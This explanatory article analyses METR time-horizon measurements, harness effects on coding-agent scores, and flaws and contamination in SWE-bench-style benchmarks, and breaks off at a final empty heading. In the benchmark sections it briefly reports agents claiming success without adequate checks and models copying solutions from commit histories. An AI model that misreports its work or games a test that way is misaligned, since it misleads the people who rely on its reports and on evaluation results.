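METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Its full title adds that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

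At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at METR's original estimate of seven months. Some accounts of the update understate the change. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months instead of seven. Four months is closer to METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2023.

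The growth has also outrun a forecast by Cotra, who follows these measurements closely. In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a one-in-five chance to anything above roughly 40 hours. With six weeks of the year left, METR reported a horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks changed in between, but the new estimates would need to contain a large error to fit the old seven-month trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours.

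### Few long tasks and wide intervals

The upper end of the chart has always rested on little data. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, objected that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples. It gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at tasks of two to four hours. The model's fitted horizon was 59 minutes because the complete failure on the longer tasks pulled the whole curve down, although the results themselves suggest a 50% point of around two hours.

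METR has responded by adding long tasks, which helps for a while. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the original task set and 2.3 times with the January set. But the upper limit for the later Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than five times the estimate. Its interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers over three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of either 131 days or 3.6 months. Cotra also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally.

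The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results assuming that the human times are uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

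Such an error does not change the doubling time, because it affects all the models equally. If every task really takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the number of doublings between two models stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would not cancel out. ErnestScribbler describes one that the published data cannot rule out. METR may have timed stronger professionals on its harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

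### The March 2026 correction and the choice of curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its time horizon calculation. The fitting procedure had included a penalty for steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that is too flat falls to 50% at too long a task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5.3 hours in January, and it was about 4.9 hours in the data that Metavert read in October.

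Later that month, METR's Alexander Barry tested how other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest available tasks, none of which takes more than 30 hours. Barry found that alternative curves could reduce the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so fitting them flattens the whole curve. Barry tested this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A 50% horizon can therefore depend on a handful of failures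 at tasks hundreds of times shorter.

A few tasks at the other end can matter just as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and when Barry left them out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Barry's explanation is that a small number of tasks can sway the result. This seems more likely than Opus 4.6 having seen the solutions during training, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

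The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest listed times are therefore likely to include many overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. Barry tried to correct for this and estimated that doing so might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

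METR's average also errs in the opposite direction, because it leaves out people who tried a task and failed, many of whom would have needed more time than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. So it isn't clear whether METR's values are too high or too low overall. Barry's alternatives mostly lowered the 50% horizons, but the results generally stayed within the published intervals. Barry still considered task selection the largest source of uncertainty.

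### When human time stops predicting difficulty

All these calculations assume that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line, and used the same curve for all the systems.

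Nguyen and Fithian's curve of task difficulty against human completion time is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is, on average, barely harder for an AI than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested the two approaches on tasks left out of the fitting, their own estimates did better on all 12 measures of accuracy.

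Early in the chart, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about four doublings. Three of those lie in the flat stretch, so they may represent a much smaller gain in ability than three doublings elsewhere.

The finding undermines recent results much less. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, and for the strongest models their curve almost coincides with METR's. They also scored each system's ability without converting difficulty back into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability on its tasks, even where the labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

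Nguyen and Fithian had no data on tasks longer than about 30 hours, and they point out that the straight line may not continue beyond that. If difficulty flattens out again somewhere between a day and a month, a modest improvement in ability will double the horizon several times. If difficulty rises more steeply, real progress will look like a slowdown. The November tasks extend into this range, so the 3.6-month doubling time depends on task lengths for which the October analysis had no data.

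### Tidy tasks and untidy work

METR acknowledges that real software work is rarely as tidy as its tasks, which have clear goals, need no knowledge of earlier discussions and end in a result that a program can score. In its 2025 paper, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

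METR responds that horizons in other fields show similar exponential trends, although at different levels. That supports the claim that AI is improving quickly in many areas, but it doesn't make a software horizon a forecast for other kinds of work. In some areas the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which the time humans took on a task had little correlation with AI success, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar finding for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

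The November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of fast AI timelines, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

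Two exercises are too few to establish how wide the gap is, but there is good reason to expect one. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, works best when a program can check the answer. METR also grades its standard tasks automatically, because this makes it practical to score more than a thousand runs per model. The time horizon therefore measures agents mainly on the kind of work their training improves fastest, and progress on tasks such as choosing a research direction or deciding what a customer needs could be considerably slower.

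## How much of a result belongs to the harness

METR can only test a model by running it in a harness, so each of its time horizons measures the model and harness together, as does every coding benchmark score. If a company releases a new model with a new version of its harness and the score rises by ten points, we can't tell from the score alone how much of the increase came from each.

### Changing one part at a time

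To measure the harness's contribution, a tester keeps the tasks and the model the same and changes only the harness. To measure the model's, the tester keeps the harness and changes the model. Doing both with at least two models and two harnesses also reveals any interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. The resolve rates in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Harness X | Harness Y |
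|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 50% |

Moving from harness X to harness Y lowers model A's score by ten points and raises model B's by ten. Both harnesses therefore average 50% across the two models, even though switching changes each model's score. The interaction is the difference between the two changes, 10 − (−10) = 20 points, and it would be zero if the harness affected both models equally. The gap between the models also depends on the harness: A leads by 20 points in X and ties with B in Y. A leaderboard that listed A in X and B in Y would show a lead of ten.

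Luck can produce such patterns too, because an interaction combines the chance errors of four scores. With 100 tasks, one run of each and independent results, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) would be about ten points here, so even a 20-point interaction would be hard to tell from luck. Using the same tasks for every pair usually reduces the error, because an unusually hard task then lowers all four scores.

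A tester can also rerun an unchanged agent to see how much its results vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) made this comparison for seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Changing the harness altered about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. On the 45 hardest tasks in an earlier version of the study, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% in both cases, according to *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026). But OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

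### Three models in six harnesses

Interactions between model and harness can be much larger with small models. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three coding models that can run on a single graphics processor: Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-4.7-Flash and Devstral-Small. It ran each model in six open-source harnesses on the same 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 1,800 runs.

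OpenCode, OpenHands, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent all use the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each action. In AutoCodeRover, the model searches for the relevant code and then writes the fix. In Agentless, the model follows a fixed series of steps and never chooses a command. The researchers left out a testing stage from both AutoCodeRover and Agentless, so the results may understate what those two can do.

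The table gives the number of tasks resolved out of 100, with millions of tokens per resolved task in brackets. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write text.

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 61 (26.3) | 51 (6.9) | 44 (6.9) |
| OpenHands | 63 (15.6) | 42 (5.1) | 54 (4.3) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 (9.5) | 49 (6.2) | 22 (9.9) |
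| SWE-agent | 22 (87.8) | 51 (11.0) | 31 (6.7) |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 (4.8) | 28 (1.2) | 27 (1.1) |
| Agentless | 39 (0.1) | 23 (0.2) | 17 (0.2) |

Of the three models, Qwen3-Coder-Next solves the most tasks in OpenHands and the fewest in SWE-agent. It solves 41 fewer tasks in SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while GLM-4.7-Flash solves nine more. The effect of switching harnesses therefore differs by 50 tasks between the two models, far more than luck could plausibly explain. Devstral-Small's best harness is OpenHands, whose maintainers helped develop the model.

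Smaller differences in the table mean little, because each pair attempted each task only once. The harnesses also had different limits on run length, and the researchers adjusted some of them during the evaluation when runs went on too long. Part of the gap between two harnesses' results may therefore come from those limits.

With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the six harnesses resolved 79 of the tasks between them, while OpenHands alone resolved 63. This doesn't show that a team would benefit from using several harnesses, because six attempts in OpenHands would probably also have resolved more tasks than one attempt, which the study didn't test.

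The token figures include failed runs, which can use a great many tokens because the harness keeps sending a growing conversation back to the model. The median run with Qwen3-Coder-Next made 169 calls to the model in SWE-agent and four in Agentless. OpenHands resolved 24 more tasks than Agentless with this model, using about 41 million tokens for each additional task.

A small model can also use more tokens than a large one. The researchers estimated from public records that GPT-5 in OpenHands resolved 70 of the same tasks at about 1.0 million tokens each, and that Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 68 at 2.8 million. Thirteen of the 18 small-model pairs resolved fewer tasks than either and used more tokens per task. Small models' tokens are usually cheaper, though, so these pairs did not necessarily cost more.

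### How the 1,100 failed runs differed

Zhao, Poskitt and Lo also sorted the 1,100 unsuccessful runs into five types. The reviewers checked each run against the types in the order below and assigned the first that fitted.

| Failure type | What happened | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange breakdown | Communication between model and harness, or the working environment, failed for good | 16 | 47 | 19 | 82 |
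| No-progress loop or budget exhaustion | The agent stalled, repeated itself or ran out of steps or tokens | 193 | 107 | 86 | 386 |
| Fault mislocalization | The agent changed none of the files that the human fix changed | 19 | 33 | 77 | 129 |
| Insufficient validation | The agent reported success without adequate checks | 18 | 41 | 82 | 141 |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | The agent changed at least one of the right files, but the fix failed the tests | 93 | 128 | 141 | 362 |

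More than half of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures were loops or exhausted budgets, but the share varied with the harness. It was 95% in SWE-agent, 64% in AutoCodeRover, 51% in OpenCode and 32% in OpenHands. The share also depended on the model. In SWE-agent, it was only 35% with GLM-4.7-Flash and 25% with Devstral-Small. A developer who saw only Qwen3-Coder-Next's SWE-agent runs might blame the model for a problem that is much rarer in another harness.

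A failure type's share can mislead when two harnesses have different numbers of failures. With Devstral-Small, insufficient validation made up 24% of failures in OpenHands (about 11 of 46) and 12% in mini-SWE-agent (about 9 of 78). The counts are close, so the lower share doesn't show that agents in mini-SWE-agent checked their work better. Loops and exhausted budgets differed much more, with about 39 failures in mini-SWE-agent and 3 in OpenHands, which is enough to account for the whole gap between the two harnesses.

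The reviewers were two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They labelled each run independently and agreed on 784 of them, or 71%. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.60, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Sonnet 5 then settled the other 316 cases, even though its own label was one of the two in dispute. Many labels could be wrong without erasing a gap as large as 95% against 32%, but a difference of a few points might disappear.

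The labels also don't prove what caused a failure. If an agent keeps repeating itself, the harness may need a better way to detect loops, but a developer would have to add one and rerun the tasks to find out.

### Why stronger models may depend less on the harness

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a modified harness that shortened old tool results as the context window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a very small window of 20,480 tokens, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. The modified harness also improved the results of three other models without being adjusted for them.

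How much a harness feature helps depends on what the model lacks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) varied the parts of one harness across four models. Managing the context helped most when the context window was small, mainly by preventing runs from overflowing it. Planning features made weaker models more accurate, but for stronger models they mostly reduced costs. Ready-made tools helped models that used the command line poorly, while the others did well with the command line alone.

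Most comparisons of newer models fit this pattern. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The choice of harness changed GLM-5.3's score by less than one point and Kimi K3's by less than two, but Inkling's by up to 7.5. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests on a single codebase and found no harness that completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent. The small model GLM-5.3-Flash scored up to 29 points lower in the more elaborate harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke existing behaviour more often in them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 stayed within five points of their mini-SWE-agent results in two of the three other harnesses.

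A model's strength only partly explains how much its score drops in a generic harness. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) examined tests by the company Ramp that compared each model's own harness with a generic one. In the generic harness, Claude Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while the much weaker GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8. But GPT-6.1 Terra also lost 9.8 points, and Muse Wonder, whose general ability score is almost the same as Terra's, lost only 0.8. A large loss could mean that the model needs special support or that its own harness is unusually good.

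The best harness may also depend on the kind of task. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, compared Anthropic's own agent software with a neutral harness, using Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks. Overall, Anthropic's software scored 48.8% and the neutral harness 50.0%. Anthropic's software trailed by 9.0 points on the 61 tasks that involved codebases but led by 23.7 points on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so the finding needs a new test.

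### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it also replaced Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, METR compared five models on its original tasks under both systems:

| Model | 50% horizon under Vivaria | 50% horizon under Inspect |
|---|---|---|
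| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the horizons. When METR compared success rates task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR attributes this to GPT-4o and o3 being somewhat sensitive to the harness and its prompts, which changed along with the rest of the software. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer under Inspect, though its success rate did not change significantly, so small differences in results can produce a large change in a horizon.

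METR also ran three of the models on the enlarged task set under both systems, and the gaps nearly disappeared. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119.

### Artificial Analysis' harness comparisons

When two rows of Artificial Analysis' table differ in both model and harness, readers can't tell from their scores which harness is better. In June 2026, for example, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor CLI vs. Opencode* gave OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 65 and Cursor CLI with GPT-5.5 a score of 62.

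Artificial Analysis has therefore run separate comparisons with the model held fixed. In August, it compared Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode, all running Opus 4.7, according to *编程智能体基准测试*, the Chinese edition of its benchmark page. A comparison with only one model can't show whether a harness's effect depends on the model.

The current version of Artificial Analysis' index can show how much the harness matters, because it runs each harness with the same two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, both at maximum reasoning effort. Each harness uses its default settings, or published settings for GLM-5.3-Flash where they exist. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* still listed the results for this version as "Coming soon". The results may exaggerate how much the harness matters for the strongest models, because GPT-6 Luna lost nearly ten points in Ramp's generic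 harness and GLM-5.3-Flash was the most sensitive model in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*.

### Did models or harnesses improve in late 2025?

Developers who noticed a sudden improvement in November 2025 were usually running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so their experience can't separate the model's effect from the harness's. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement over this period came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart doesn't show this because METR tests models in its own harness. According to the post, a major update to Claude Code accompanied the release of Opus 4.5. The studies by Lewis and by Zhao, Poskitt and Lo support the general idea that a different harness can greatly change a model's results, although Lewis used a tiny context window and Zhao, Poskitt and Lo used small models.

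METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with METR's usual harnesses and found no significant difference in models' time horizons. The usual harnesses are ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%.

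Models also improved greatly without the companies' harnesses. Under Inspect, the time horizon on METR's original tasks rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 270 minutes for Opus 4.5, released that November. This suggests that, for unattended work on well-defined tasks, better models contributed more to the gains than better harnesses did.

METR's tests are weaker evidence about harnesses as most developers use them. METR's agents get no human help, whereas people usually use Claude Code and Codex interactively and correct the agent as it works. In the tests, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though no user was present. A harness that makes an agent easier to steer could save a developer hours without raising the agent's unattended success rate. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for Codex, though it doubted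 that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR's test compared Claude Code with a different harness, but the dispute is about how much Claude Code itself improved. A direct test would run Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and Opus 4.5 in both the September and the late-November versions of Claude Code. Each of the four pairs would attempt the same tasks several times, then do a second round in which developers could intervene. If Sonnet 4.5 gained most of the improvement from the newer Claude Code, most of the credit would belong to the harness. If Opus 4.5 did nearly as well in the older version, most of the credit would belong to the model. If only the new model in the new harness did much better, the improvement would be an interaction, and the credit couldn't be meaningfully divided between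 them.

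## Errors in the benchmarks themselves

Comparisons between models and harnesses are only as reliable as the grading. SWE-bench and many of its successors grade agents with tests that developers wrote to confirm that one fix worked. Those developers had no reason to make sure that the tests would accept every other good fix and reject every bad one, so an agent can fail after completing the task or pass without completing it.

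### Correct work that fails

Some tests are too narrow because they require a detail that the task doesn't specify. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns pylint, which checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to make type hints appear in the diagrams. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which was introduced in the human fix and isn't mentioned in the task. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with another name, the import crashes and the agent fails before the tests check any diagrams.

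The detail that a test requires can also be a specific value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which a date-selection widget crashes when someone submits a very large year. The test requires the repaired widget to return exactly `0-0-0`. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

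Other tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. A SymPy developer fixed three separate problems with the function `nthroot_mod` in one pull request, and the hidden tests cover all three. The benchmark task describes only one, a missing root at zero. OpenAI found that models often fixed this problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. An agent might guess the right function name in the pylint task, but here it would have to fix two bugs it hadn't been told about.

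To find tests that are too strict, Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and hidden tests. They flagged a task only if both models judged that some reasonable, correct fix would fail the tests. Among tasks already classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of those with too-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks, compared with 88% of the rest.

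Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements and then regraded 2,186 failed code changes. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more changes pass, including wrong ones, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. In that comparison, 29% of the failed changes passed. The difference suggests that the original tests had rejected a good deal of correct work, though some of the 61% may still be wrong in the parts that the looser tests no longer check.

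Some tests rely on names or other details missing from the task description, and how often this happens seems to depend on how the benchmark was built. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for such tests in five benchmarks. In the benchmarks whose task descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, a third or more of the tasks had them. Almost no tasks did in the benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

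### Wrong work that passes

Another Django task is to change how the framework passes a password to the command-line client of PostgreSQL, a database system. The required method accepts only text, so the human-written fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password `secret`, which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 changes that omitted the conversion and passed this test, but would fail if the password were, say, a number.

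Some tests are so weak that code can pass without doing what the task requires. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one task in the original SWE-Bench Pro was to add a cache, a store of recent results, to the software project flipt. The tests checked only error handling, so an agent could pass with one function that never saved anything to the cache and another that always reported finding nothing there.

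Yu and colleagues measured how weak tests affect scores by having models write plausible but wrong changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, then write tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 changes that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

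New tests can be too strict. The Django issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a correct fix has to handle them. The researchers tried to remove requirements specific to the human fix, but they relied on models to identify these. The models may have missed some, so the true score could be higher than 62.2%.

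The two studies' corrections move scores in opposite directions. Stronger tests lowered the top 30 agents' resolve rates by an average of 14.6 points. Counting every change that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would add 33 to 60 resolved tasks to each top-30 submission, or 7 to 12 points. The errors may partly cancel out in the average score, but not for each agent. Aggarwal and Hu's correction alone would change the rank of 28 of the 30.

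### Solutions seen in training

SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, so a model may have seen the bug report, the fix and the tests during training. Researchers call this leakage or contamination. It especially helps on tasks with unfair tests, because the model can recall details that the description leaves out. In one Django task, the hidden tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added in Django 4.1 or 4.2, and it was in fact added in 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

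OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, using 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recited the main points of the bug report and the corrected line of code.

Earlier work tested whether models could name the file that needed fixing without seeing the codebase. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, reports a best result of 76% on SWE-bench and 53% on files from outside it. The 53% is a useful baseline because it suggests that models know a lot about popular code in general, not only about the benchmark's tasks. Also, a model's ability to recite a fix when questioned doesn't prove that it relies on that fix during a run.

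In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested that by disguising the codebases. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the bug, without changing what the software did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. On SWE-bench Verified, the resolve rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

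On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise left resolve rates unchanged, although the agents needed more effort. Familiarity with the old codebases therefore seems to explain much of the drop, rather than the disguise making the code harder to work with. Some of that familiarity is legitimate, since a human developer who knows Django well also works faster in it.

Leakage can affect scores far more on one benchmark than on another. When *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated, the resolve rates of the ten leading submissions fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench.

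### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified before introducing the benchmark in August 2024. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark.

OpenAI audited the 138 benchmark tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for unrequested behaviour in 18.8%, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

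The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Starting from failures is also a poor way to find weak tests, because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI had also found some leakage in that benchmark, but the cases were rarer and less serious, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

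### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted five months. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, which are longer and described in more detail than those in SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks.

An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first review, agents based on Codex ran tests, read the surrounding code and studied the failed attempts, repeating the investigation several times. A researcher made the final judgment and found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's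 analysis. They found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the overall figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

The two reviews differed most on weak tests. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both may have missed broken tasks.

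OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But Scale AI and Reflection AI, the companies behind the revised benchmark, also found widespread problems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped another 89, or 66% in total. This share is much higher than OpenAI's partly because it includes every task that needed its own repair, however small. For 228 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading setup or to a note about the working environment.

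In 141 tasks, the main problem was that the instructions left out a requirement. One task asked agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required `Sample`, but agents following the instructions returned `Sample.app`. No agent had solved the original version. After engineers added a sentence about removing the `.app` ending, all five agents tested solved the task.

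The engineers generally corrected the instructions and left the hidden tests unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then had to solve the task from the new text. On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%. This confirms that faulty tasks caused many of the earlier failures, but it doesn't mean Opus 5 can do nearly any programming job. The new instructions are more precise, and the fixes were public before the models were released, so the models may have memorized some of them.

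The faults in the original tasks also can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, because they were there throughout the eight months. Better agents must account for a large part of it, and leakage and cheating may have contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

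### What a score means when tasks are broken

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject correct work unless it matches a detail missing from the task description. An agent that solves every task correctly but matches none of these details scores 70. The flawed tasks also understate progress. If such an agent improves from 90% to 100% on the 70 sound tasks, its total score rises by only seven points, from 63 to 70.

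Suppose that an agent can pass some of the 30 if it has memorized the missing details. Agent A solves 90% of the sound tasks and has memorized none of these details, so it scores 63. Agent B solves only 80% of the sound tasks, which is 56, but passes 12 others from memory and scores 68. B scores five points higher, although A would do better on new work. Any score above 70 on this benchmark is a warning sign, because the agent must have passed some tasks on which correct work alone isn't enough. A score of 78, for example, would require passing at least eight of them.

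If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified rejected all correct work, an agent that submitted only correct work could pass at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. The strongest models reached roughly 95% by mid-2026, so they must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks.

A score of 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro means passing about 587 of its 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests make a task easier to pass and could explain about 30 of these passes. At least 26 more must have come from tasks with some other fault. The equivalent minimum using the engineers' count is 36.

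An agent can pass such a task without remembering the solution. It can guess an obvious function name or infer it from nearby code, and the engineers who called the task broken may have been wrong. A score above the supposed limit is a good reason to examine how the agent passed the tasks labeled faulty, but it doesn't prove leakage.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

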